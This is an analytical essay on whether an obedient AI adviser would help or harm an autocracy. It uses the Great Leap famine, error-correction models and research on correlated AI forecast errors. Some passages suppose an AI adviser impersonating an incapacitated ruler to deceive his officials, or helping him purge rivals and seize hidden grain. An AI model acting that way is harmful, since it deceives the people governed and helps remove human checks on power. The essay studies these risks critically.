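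Now suppose he can purge the insiders, but doing so would cost him 400 because he would lose some able generals. He refuses bribes up to 500, which is half of all bribes. An adviser that reads the insiders' messages and identifies the three plotters might cut the cost to 100, because he would not have to purge the other seven. He then refuses only one bribe in eight, and he stays in power after taking the rest. If the cost falls to zero, he takes every bribe.

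The model dates from 2007 and doesn't mention AI, so its link to AI is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because autocrats already buy AI to find opponents. Looking for a plotter among ten generals also produces far fewer false alarms than scanning a million citizens, though the plotters would be more careful about what they wrote.

Giving the insiders an adviser of their own, so that they all see the ruler's errors at the same time, could make him behave worse. Gilli and Li (2021) found in a related model that better information can lead a dictator to make worse choices. A bad ruler imitates a good one only while the people judging him are unsure which he is. If they already know from an accurate system that he is corrupt, good behaviour can't restore his reputation, so he may as well take what he can before they act. They could remove him sooner if they are strong enough to survive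 without him. Otherwise, they would lose the good behaviour and still have him as ruler.

### Does a ruler who errs less need less correcting?

The best reply to this argument is that a ruler with an excellent adviser makes fewer mistakes, so there is less to correct. Removing rulers also has drawbacks. Coups can turn into civil wars, term limits push out good leaders, and the next ruler may be no better.

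Simple arithmetic supports the reply. The number of bad policies in force at any time is the number of new ones each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. A ruler who gets six big decisions a year wrong, and whose mistakes each last five years, has 30 bad policies in force. If an adviser cuts the new mistakes to two a year, the country is better off as long as each lasts less than 15 years.

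However, the adviser will have caught the mistakes that are easy to recognise, so those that remain will be ones that neither it nor the ruler can see, or that he insisted on against its advice. He is unlikely to reverse either kind himself. If each lasts as long as his rule, say 30 years, the country ends up with 60 bad policies instead of 30. A single war can also do more harm than dozens of smaller errors.

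The reply also assumes that the ruler goes on wanting the same things. Suppose a road costs him $10 million and brings in $2 million a year in extra taxes. If he expects to rule for another 20 years, he gains $30 million by building it. If he expects only four, he loses $2 million. An adviser with his medical records and an accurate view of his rivals could tell him that he has four years left. He would then cancel the road, which is the right decision by his own standard, but the country would have been better off with a ruler who overestimated how long he would last. If the winner effect is real, his goals may drift even without such news, and an obedient adviser will serve the new ones.

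An AI adviser can help an ageing ruler by remembering what he forgets and summarising what he no longer reads, but somebody still has to notice when he can no longer decide at all. After Salazar came out of his coma, his aides reportedly let him believe that he was still governing Portugal. This did little harm because the president had already replaced him.

An AI adviser could be used to hide a ruler's decline from his officials. A system that had worked for him for ten years could draft decrees in his style and answer his ministers' questions as he would have. Because it would obey whoever held the password, his family or guards could keep it running after he had stopped understanding what it wrote, and officials would have trouble telling the difference.

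When the ruler dies, his successor may inherit the AI adviser. A weak heir would benefit from good advice and a full record of what his predecessor had tried. But he would also inherit the files on everyone's loyalty and could use them however he wanted. Any restraint the old ruler had built into the system would last only until the new one gave different orders. A ruler who relied on the adviser instead of a deputy may also leave nobody with experience of governing.

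A new leader often corrects old mistakes because he sees them differently. Hua Guofeng wanted to keep Mao's policies and Deng did not, so it mattered who was in charge. If both had relied on the same AI adviser, and it had been wrong about how farmers respond to prices, Deng would have received the same wrong advice as Hua. He could have ignored it, as rulers often do, but then the country would have depended on his own judgment again.

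## The Great Leap famine: four failures in one disaster

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Party officials merged almost all peasant households into communes, and about 41 million people left farming, many of them for iron and steel works or city factories. The famine that followed was the deadliest in history. Estimates run from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

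Most of the deaths came in 1960. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft, count deaths above the normal rate of 1955–57 and get about 1 million in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Their total is close to the lowest estimate. The puzzle is why the government began nationwide relief only in early 1961, when some 15 million people had already died.

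### 1958: the imaginary harvest

In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, roughly ten times the national average for grain. Other places claimed more within days, and officials called each new record a "sputnik". By September someone in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre.

Provinces also exaggerated their harvests. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with statisticians' later corrections. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13%, while Sichuan reported twice what it had grown and Shandong about four times. Together, the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes but had grown 186 million.

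Mao's government did not believe all of this. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, told Mao that he had allowed for exaggeration and expected a national harvest of 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was 200 million. Even Tan's worst case was only a tenth below what the 22 provinces had claimed, when he needed to cut their claims by more than half. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the superior discounts correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao's wishful thinking stopped him from doing so.

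The leaders acted on the false figures. Some worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed planting less and resting the land. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. At the average yield of 1958, those 12 million hectares would have produced about 19 million tonnes, compared with a fall in the whole harvest of about 30 million. The 19 million is an upper estimate of the loss from the decision to plant less, since some of the land was probably poor and some may have gone unsown because its farmers had left.

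This cut is the best evidence that Mao was deceived about the 1958 harvest. Even a ruler who didn't care whether peasants starved would have wanted grain for his cities and for export, so he would have had no reason to plant less unless he believed he had too much.

Nothing outside the chain of command contradicted the reports. The government had closed the private grain markets, so shortages could not show up as rising prices, and the newspapers celebrated the record harvests. When leaders toured the countryside, local officials staged what they saw. Accurate figures did exist in some places. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them.

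### 1959: following the grain

Fan and colleagues infer what the leaders in Beijing believed in 1959 from what happened to the grain, since those beliefs can't be observed directly. From 1958, Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send to the rest of the country, and provincial leaders decided how much of the remainder to sell back to villages that had run short. If Beijing knew that a province's harvest had failed, it should have demanded less grain from that province, and if the provincial leaders knew, they should have sold more back to the villages.

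For every year from 1954 to 1966 they estimate, in simplified form,

change in flow = β · harvest shortfall + province effect + year effect + controls + error

Both the flow and the harvest shortfall are measured from the province's average for 1955–57. β is the number of extra tonnes that moved for each tonne of shortfall, and it has a separate value for each year. The table shows the results for a shortfall of 100 tonnes. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 1% level.

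| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain returned to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28* | +22* |
| 1956 | −29* | +26* |
| 1958 | −3 | +13* |
| 1959 | +4 | +15* |
| 1960 | −4 | +11* |
| 1961 | −12* | +5* |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests along the great rivers, Beijing took much less grain from the affected provinces. In 1959 and 1960 it made no measurable allowance for failed harvests, while provincial leaders were already returning grain to the villages. For each missing tonne, they returned less than Beijing had allowed in the flood years, when it still controlled how much grain went back. This may be partly because they had to do it secretly. A province that had reported a record harvest could hardly explain why its peasants needed food, and officials who emptied a granary without permission risked punishment.

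Beijing had grain it could have distributed during the famine. China exported a net 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s, and still exported about 2.7 million in 1960. At 200 kilograms per person, the 1959 exports alone would have fed about 20 million people for a year. Granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

The method's weakness is that it infers what Beijing knew from what it did. Leaders who knew that a province was starving and took its grain anyway would have produced the same pattern in the table. Fan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the centre would have helped if it had known, citing its response to the floods of the mid-1950s. But helping flood victims in 1954 did not require Mao to give up anything he cared about, whereas helping the hungry in 1959 would have meant slowing the Leap. The provincial half of the result is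 firmer, since officials don't return grain to villages they believe have plenty.

### Quotas that ignored the harvest

It may be possible to explain a large part of the deaths without lies. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death, but the grain was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per head, which was not true in any other period they studied.

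Their explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Planners estimated each region's coming harvest from past ones, left the peasants enough to go on working and took the rest. They set the quota in advance and could not easily change it when the harvest came in. What each peasant kept was therefore

planned ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

Meng and colleagues call the term in brackets the production gap. Suppose the planned ration is 250 kilograms a year and a person needs 180 to survive. A fertile region expects to grow 500 kilograms per person and a poor one expects 300, so their quotas are 250 and 50. Then both harvests fall by 15%. The fertile region grows 425, hands over 250 and keeps 175, which is too little. The poor region grows 255, hands over 50 and keeps 205. If the two populations are equal, the regions keep an average of 190 kilograms per person, which is enough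 for everyone to survive, but people in the fertile region starve.

To test this, Meng and colleagues used past harvests and growth to estimate what planners would have expected. They estimated actual production from data that officials had no motive to falsify, such as weather and land suitability. Provinces with larger gaps between the two estimates had more deaths. Meng and colleagues calculate from the size of this relationship that the quota system explains 32–43% of the famine's deaths, though they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

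Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not inherently rigid. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, a province whose harvest fell also faced a lower quota. After the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million, and the province received grain instead of sending it. The two findings can be reconciled because a flood on the Yangtze was visible to everyone and embarrassed no official, while a poor harvest scattered over thousands of communes, after officials had boasted for a year, was much harder for Beijing to detect.

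So this is mainly an information failure, and one that can happen without anyone lying. If the true harvest figures had reached the planners before they collected the grain each November, they could have adjusted the quotas as they did in 1954. It is also a judgment failure, because planners who know that their figures arrive late should leave a margin. In the example, a ration of 260 kilograms instead of 250 would have kept everyone alive. The 32–43% doesn't measure the effect of false reports, because the expected harvests behind it are based on past growth and leave out the exaggerated claims of 1958.

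### Ambition and fear

The best-known estimate of how much officials' careers contributed to the famine's death toll is no longer usable. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by James Kung and Shuo Chen, reported that the political rank of provincial leaders explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. In 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can recalculate the figure.

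Kung (2014) returned to the question in *The Emperor Strikes Back*. The party's Central Committee had full members and, below them, alternates who could hope for promotion. Kung compared provincial leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, since they should have been alike in most other ways. The difference between the groups in how much grain they took from the peasants was three times as large near the line as it was overall. This fits the idea that officials closest to promotion pushed hardest for results, as in the later contests over GDP growth. However, China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a handful of leaders can have been near the line, and Kung's result does not give a new share of deaths to replace the old one.

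The evidence that fear led officials to exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that ambition did. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party and then turned on the people who offered it, in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. The party branded nearly half a million people as rightists, and about 60% of those branded in a sample of 83 counties were government officials. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), a draft paper, compares about 1,400 counties. Where the purge had been heavier, the surviving officials exaggerated more and took more grain, and more people later died.

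Heavily purged counties may have differed from others before the purge, so He and Wu also compared counties that the Communist army happened to capture a little earlier or a little later in the civil war. Those captured later had noticeably more purge victims and, a decade after their capture, more famine deaths. The purge did not noticeably change who ran the counties, which suggests that it worked by frightening the officials who stayed.

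The state claimed 80–90% of any reported surplus, so a county that had invented a surplus still had to deliver that share. Its leaders then accused the peasants of hiding grain and sent squads to search their houses and beat them.

Local leaders still had some room to choose. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui but 12.3 per thousand in Shaanxi, where it was barely above the national rate before the famine. Harvests and quotas account for some of the difference. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county figures to argue against placing the blame squarely on Mao and the leadership, although he agrees that the centre's zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths.

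### What Mao knew

This leaves open whether Mao was deceived or knew and carried on. The historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in Chinese party archives between 2005 and 2009, says Mao knew and carried on. In *Key Arguments*, he calls the belief that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth", at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), he writes that Mao received many reports from the countryside and knew about the horror.

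His most quoted evidence is the minutes of a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. Mao spoke of procuring up to a third of the grain. He also said that when food ran short, half the population should be left to die and the rest should eat properly.

Bernstein (2013), reviewing the archival collection *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (ed. Zhou Xun), reads the same minutes differently. He thinks the remark was hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half of humanity in a nuclear war. Other critics of Dikötter take it as a metaphor for industrial projects, which the leaders were deciding whether to cut. The preceding sentence, in which Mao says that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap, supports their reading. The one-third figure is also ambiguous. Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain, but he did not say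 whether that included grain later returned to the villages. Counting returned grain, the state had taken nearly 30% before the Leap, so a third need not have been a drastic increase.

Whatever Mao meant, Bernstein thinks his words helped inspire the brutal grain collection of 1959–60, when the state seized 39.7% of a much smaller crop. Soon after the meeting, a poster in Shandong said that Chairman Mao had given orders to let half the population starve.

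Mao's behaviour on other occasions is better evidence than one sentence. In October 1958 he expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan province, and shortly after the Shanghai meeting he was worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. These reactions suggest he was not indifferent to famine, but they also show he knew about it.

*Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou Xun, 2016) argues from the archives that the leadership knew a great deal about the famine. In April 1958, the Central Committee's own office compiled a summary that listed severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Shandong alone, 670,000 people had no food. When Yunnan reported its deaths that autumn and blamed its own officials, Mao called it "a good report" and said the province had learned its lesson. Soon afterwards, the province's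 leader became minister of public security.

Zhou also found that much of the information about the famine never reached the leadership. In one county in Anhui, more than 85,000 people died in 1960, but officials reported 68,000. A party secretary in Guizhou had the police confiscate about 100 letters of complaint. One letter, addressed to Mao, described mass starvation, and its author ended up in hard labour.

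Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) gives the interpretation that fits most of this. In late 1958 Mao condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and he recognised that they did it for fear of being called rightists. He demanded an end to the abuses but would not give up the Leap. In the summer of 1959 he revived the pressure that he knew had caused them, and he did not speak of abnormal deaths again until the spring of 1960, when he did too little to stop them. Bernstein calls this wilfulness. In this report's terms it was a judgment failure, because Mao had the facts he needed about how the famine worked and drew the wrong conclusion. That failure produced the next information failure.

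### Lushan

Somebody might have stopped Mao in July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Mao had spent months trying to curb the Leap's worst excesses. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a marshal of the army, wrote him a long letter criticising the Leap's radicalism and the false harvest reports. Fan and colleagues note that the letter did not mention famine. Either Peng did not know how bad things were, or he judged that he could not say so even in a private letter.

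Mao had Peng's letter copied and handed round, and denounced him. He reportedly told the meeting that if the army followed Peng, he would go back to the countryside and raise another army. The others had reason to believe that breaking with Mao could split the party. They sided with Mao, and Peng lost his post.

Peng saw the error and dared to say so, but nobody at Lushan would act against Mao. His criticism also left the country worse off than if he had kept quiet, because Mao now had to prove him wrong. Mao revived the Leap and started a new campaign against rightists inside the party. The party labeled 3.65 million officials and activists as rightists in 1959–60, and in 1961 it admitted that 70% of the cases had been mistakes. In the autumn after Lushan, the harvest was down by about 15%, but hardly any official would have dared to report a shortage. A few did in 1959. Beijing asked them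 to solve the shortages themselves, and some months later they reported that they had.

The villages ran out of grain in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, about a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of the deaths there on 24 October 1960. The report shocked him, and he blamed class enemies among the lower officials. He also stopped relying on the usual channels and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961.

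Policy then changed quickly. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961, after less than 0.1 million in 1960. The state cut its quotas and sent millions of workers back to the fields. Deaths fell to a fifth of the 1960 level, although villages kept less grain per head in 1961 than in any other year of the famine. Relief was not the only reason for the fall, since many of the weakest people had already died and peasants got back their private plots.

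Mao himself corrected the policy, two years late, and nobody removed him, though his colleagues sidelined him for a while after a conference in early 1962 where he had to criticise himself. In 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution, which destroyed Liu Shaoqi.

### The adviser, if Mao was deceived

Suppose Mao had wanted a true picture and had an obedient AI adviser from the start of the Leap. In 1958 the adviser could have rejected the harvest figures without any secret information. China had harvested about 195 million tonnes in 1957, so even Tan's worst case required the harvest almost to double in a year, while millions of farmers were away making steel. An adviser that knew how slowly yields rise elsewhere would have guessed something close to the truth. It could also have asked for the genuine figures that Xue had told his provincial directors to keep.

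A better estimate in November 1958 would probably have prevented the cut in planting and some of the exports, but it might not have ended the boasting. He and Wu, drawing on Bernstein, write that Mao praised the sputniks because he needed them to silence colleagues who doubted the Leap. Mao could have learned the real figure in private and gone on praising the false one, and officials would still have owed grain that they had only claimed to harvest.

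The adviser could have saved the most lives in the autumn of 1959, between the harvest and the collection. If relief had begun then and worked as well as it did in 1961, about 8 million fewer people would have died in 1960, by the low count of Fan and colleagues. That assumption is generous, for the reasons already given, but the grain was there and Beijing had the trains to move it.

The facts would have been harder to get than in 1958, because officials had more reason to hide them after Lushan. Today satellites could show how much land was under crops and how well they were growing. Population records would have been less useful to an adviser looking for missing people, because many were inflated. In Xinyang, according to Zhou, almost every brigade padded its population figures, and the census report included more than 140,000 people who did not exist. Villages elsewhere did the same to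 get larger rations.

The adviser might also have spared Mao the quarrel with Peng. Peng was a marshal with an army behind him, and his criticism soon reached other leaders. Mao was already retreating from some of the Leap's policies that spring, and if a machine had made the same points in private, he could have given way without appearing to lose.

By 1960 an AI adviser could have helped mainly by shortening the delay before Beijing learned of the deaths. Xinyang's leaders hid a million deaths from Beijing for six months after the worst was over, and a sceptical adviser could have pressed Mao to send people to look. Mao sent his bodyguards only after the report on Xinyang had reached him, though he could have sent them a year earlier without an AI's advice.

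### The adviser, if he was not

If Dikötter is right that Mao knew about the deaths, he would have learned nothing new from a more accurate report of them in 1958, since he had read about Yunnan and thought the matter settled. But an adviser could still have helped correct his belief that the deaths would achieve something. In August 1958 he told the party leaders that many people had died for the revolution and asked why the same could not be done now. He wanted grain and steel, but the Leap led to a smaller harvest, a bill for imported food and a loss of standing in his own party. A convincing forecast of these results might have changed his mind, even though the deaths had not.

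After Lushan, Mao wanted to defeat Peng, and an obedient AI adviser would have helped him. Seven in ten of the party's rightist labels were wrong. An AI that read officials' letters and reports would have accused fewer innocent people and found more of those who really doubted the Leap, some of whom were probably quietly demanding less of their villages.

An AI adviser that cross-checked records to expose invented harvests would also have exposed hidden grain. Provincial leaders fed peasants from granaries whose stocks they misreported to Beijing, and Dikötter describes people surviving because they hid food and tricked the state. With accurate accounts, a ruler determined to meet his quotas would have taken some of the food that was keeping people alive.

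In 1960 the same ruler could have used accurate figures to decide which provinces could bear another grain collection. He might have spared some, if only to keep enough farmers alive for the next harvest, but he would have seen the figures as a planning problem.

Mao seems to have been deceived about the harvest in 1958 but to have known a good deal about the hunger, and after Lushan he avoided learning more, so the record fits neither case exactly. He would have been most willing to listen to an adviser in late 1958, when few people had yet died. By the autumn of 1959, when the next grain collection was about to cause millions of deaths, he had just purged Marshal Peng Dehuai for telling him less than the adviser would have needed to, and he could have silenced the adviser with one instruction.

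## What changes when only some failures are repaired

Accurate reports might have changed Mao's plans before Lushan, but probably not after it. How much a ruler gains from fixing one failure depends on how severe the others are, and a small model shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a government has adopted a bad policy. The policy ends if the truth about it reaches the ruler (probability a), he draws the right conclusion (b) and officials carry out his order to stop (c). If any of these steps fails, the policy can still end because someone overrules or replaces him (d). The chance that it ends is

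P = abc + (1 − abc) · d

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Let a be 0.3, b 0.5, c 0.6 and d 0.05. The ruler's own route then works 9% of the time, and P is 13.6%. The table shows what happens if information improves to 0.95, judgment to 0.9, officials to 0.9 and correction to 0.8.

| What improves | Chance that the policy ends |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.6% |
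| Information | 32.1% |
| Judgment | 20.4% |
| Officials | 17.8% |
| Information and judgment | 53.7% |
| Information, judgment and officials | 78.1% |
| Correction | 81.8% |
| All four | 95.4% |

Improving information alone adds about 18 points and improving judgment alone about 7, but improving both adds 40. A ruler with poor judgment misreads much of the better information, and good judgment helps little when the reports are false.

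Correction, by contrast, reduces the gain from repairing the other three. Better information adds only 4 points once d is 0.8, because somebody would have ended most bad policies anyway.

Correction alone does better than the other three together partly because I gave it a large improvement. If d rose only to 0.5, P would be 54.5%, about the same as with better information and judgment. I also assumed that the people who can overrule the ruler know that the policy is failing, and I left out the good policies they might stop by mistake.

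If the ruler does not want to know the truth, b might be only 0.05. Then P starts at 5.9%, and raising a to 0.95 lifts it only to 7.7%. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen 2013) describes a similar pattern in East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose sharply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the income structure of 1990 hardly changes the distribution of incomes, because losing a job cost people little then. Adding it to the income structure of a few years later has an extreme effect.

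### Dividing the credit

Suppose an AI adviser improves both the ruler's information and his judgment, and P rises by 40 points. If information improves first, it adds 18.5 points and judgment then adds 21.7. If judgment improves first, it adds 6.8 points and information then adds 33.3. Information therefore accounts for 46% of the gain if it improves first and 83% if it improves second.

Measuring each repair by how much would be lost without it doesn't settle the matter either, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) discuss a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Without smoking, the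 worker's risk would have been 0.67% instead of 4.51%, so smoking accounts for 85% of the risk. By the same reasoning asbestos accounts for 79%, and the two shares add up to 164%.

The usual solution is to average over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players. With two repairs there are two orders, so information's share is the average of 18.5 and 33.3 points, or about 65% of the total gain, and judgment's share is the other 35%. Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally whenever both exposures played a part, which gives the same result as averaging the two orders: 52% for smoking, 46% for asbestos and the rest for the worker's background risk.

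The four repairs can be made in 24 orders. Averaged over these orders, correction accounts for 58% of the total gain, information for 22%, judgment for 12% and officials for 8%.

According to *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), this decomposition is the only method with four desirable properties. The shares add up to the whole, and they don't depend on the order in which the factors are considered. A factor that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero. If two outcomes are added together or rescaled, their shares change in the same way.

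These properties make the division consistent, but the result still depends on several choices, including the starting point. If b starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5 and still rises to 0.9, information's share of the joint gain falls from 65% to 37%. A share calculated for one ruler in one situation could therefore be quite wrong for another.

The shares of blame also depend on how finely one divides the failures. Suppose the dam leaks because the survey was wrong and the contractor cheated, and either alone would have made it leak. Averaging gives each half the blame. If an investigator counts the cheating as two failures, too little cement and too few drains, and either would have caused a leak, the contractor's share rises to two-thirds, though nothing about the dam has changed.

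Biewen also objects that averaging hides the part of an effect that exists only because two factors changed together. He would report that part separately. In the example, 18.5 points come from information alone, 6.8 from judgment alone and 14.8 from the combination. A ruler who buys an adviser that only informs him gets the 18.5 points and none of the 14.8, but he can't tell this from information's averaged share of 65%.

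The average also gives unlikely orders of repair the same weight as likely ones. In half of the 24 orders, the ruler lets others overrule him before he improves his information. Few autocrats would do that, but many would happily buy an AI adviser to improve their information.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct way to divide an outcome among its causes. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, compare several measures of how much a cause contributes and find that they disagree, with no clear reason to prefer one. When lightning starts a forest fire, for example, the oxygen in the air is more necessary than the lightning, since a careless smoker might have started the fire instead. But the lightning comes closer to being enough by itself, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

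The same ambiguity affects the Great Leap famine. Mao's power was also unchecked in years without famine, so it resembles the oxygen in a fire, while the inflated harvest reports of 1958 resemble the lightning. Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the deaths to the quota system. Even if that estimate is sound, the other causes aren't limited to the remaining deaths, since most of the deaths attributed to quotas may also have required a ruler whom nobody could stop.

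Anyone deciding what to repair needs to know how much a repair would add, given what else is likely to change, but doesn't need to know the shares.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

The model follows one policy, but a government makes thousands of decisions. If the whole state relies on one AI adviser, many of those decisions can go wrong at once.

Suppose each of 30 provinces decides every year how much grain to store, and the national reserve can rescue up to ten provinces that store too little. If the provinces decide separately and each is wrong 20% of the time, six fail in an average year. More than ten fail in only about one year in 40, and the reserve falls short by an average of 0.04 provinces a year. If all 30 instead follow one adviser that is wrong only 5% of the time, the average number of failures drops to 1.5 a year. But all 30 then fail together in one year out of 20,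 and the reserve can't help 20 of them, so it falls short by an average of one province a year. Following the adviser therefore cuts the number of mistakes to a quarter but leaves about 25 times as many provinces without help.

Asking many copies of the same system barely helps. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI agents built on the same language model made the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of N forecasters is ρ, they are worth about

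N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By this formula, even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only about 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

Models from different companies may not be much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Spiro says human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that figure from other research. The models tested are also several generations old. Newer ones make fewer errors, but those errors may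 be just as correlated.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if people were simply learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. A district official might have plenty of reason to copy a model.

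Shared advice can even make people's errors more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, 5.1 points below what independent errors would have given. Among participants who had AI help while they worked, that shortfall was only 2.3 points. The AI may have removed mistakes that most people were making, while everyone still formed their own opinion. Officials ordered to follow the AI might not benefit in the same way.

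Human advisers aren't independent either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people make correlated errors because they share a culture, biases and information. In autocracies, inspectors' errors are also correlated because they are all guessing the opinion of the same ruler. In 1958, for example, provincial leaders across China overstated the harvest. Replacing many inspectors with one AI adviser might therefore lose less independence than the grain example suggests.

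Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of shared algorithms. In their simulations of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, one algorithm that pooled every firm's information did best. Separate algorithms came close, and a single algorithm with only one estimate of each candidate did worse. Their defence also relies on competition, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But a governor has much less reason to depart from the national adviser's advice, because he embarrasses the ruler if he turns out to be right.

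The pooling result suggests that a ruler should protect his separate sources of information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It finds that rerunning the same algorithm on the same data does little to reduce shared errors, and that more data are needed.

The ruler could also keep some human judgment separate from the machine. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and a machine judge a case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and otherwise a majority vote settles it. A ministry could require officials to record their own estimates before they see the adviser's. But if their superiors reward those who come closest to the machine, officials will start guessing its estimate, as Prendergast's inspector guessed his ruler's opinion. They may also consult it beforehand.

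A ruler who keeps his advisers independent will hear them disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 94% of the time, but about 95% of the time at least two advisers are on each side. Even when they split eight to six, the majority is right 85% of the time.

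A ruler who mistakes disagreement among his advisers for incompetence may replace a good panel with one adviser that never contradicts itself. If his 14 advisers nearly always agree on hard questions, he should suspect that they are copying one another or him.

### Repairs that make things worse

In the model, c is the chance that officials carry out the order to stop a bad policy. But the same officials carry out the policy itself until the order comes. Suppose they carry out a share c of whatever the ruler orders, and that a policy does no damage if it ends in time. The expected damage, as a share of the worst possible, is then

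c · (1 − P)

With the starting figures, the expected damage is 0.6 × 0.864, or 52%. If the officials improve to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the bad policy ends slightly more often, but the expected damage rises to 74%. If information and judgment have already improved, the same improvement cuts the damage from 28% to 20%. In this model, better execution reduces the damage only when the ruler's own route, abc, already stops more than about half of bad policies.

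Better execution also makes good orders work better, so a country with a sensible ruler can benefit overall. The danger is greatest under a ruler who makes few but enormous mistakes.

During the Great Leap famine, some provincial leaders saved lives by quietly returning grain to the villages. If obedient software had controlled the granaries, it would not have released that grain without permission.

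Improving the ruler's information can also backfire if it helps him crush the people who could overrule him. In an autocracy with a strong party, where d is 0.4 and the other figures are as before, a bad policy ends 45% of the time. An adviser that raises a to 0.95 without affecting the party increases that chance to 57%. But if the ruler also uses the adviser to find and purge his rivals, and d falls to 0.05, the chance drops to 32%. The adviser leaves the country worse off if d falls below about 0.24.

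A personalist ruler with a d of 0.05 already faces almost no check that an obedient adviser could remove. On these figures, such an adviser does the most harm where a party or an army can still restrain the ruler.
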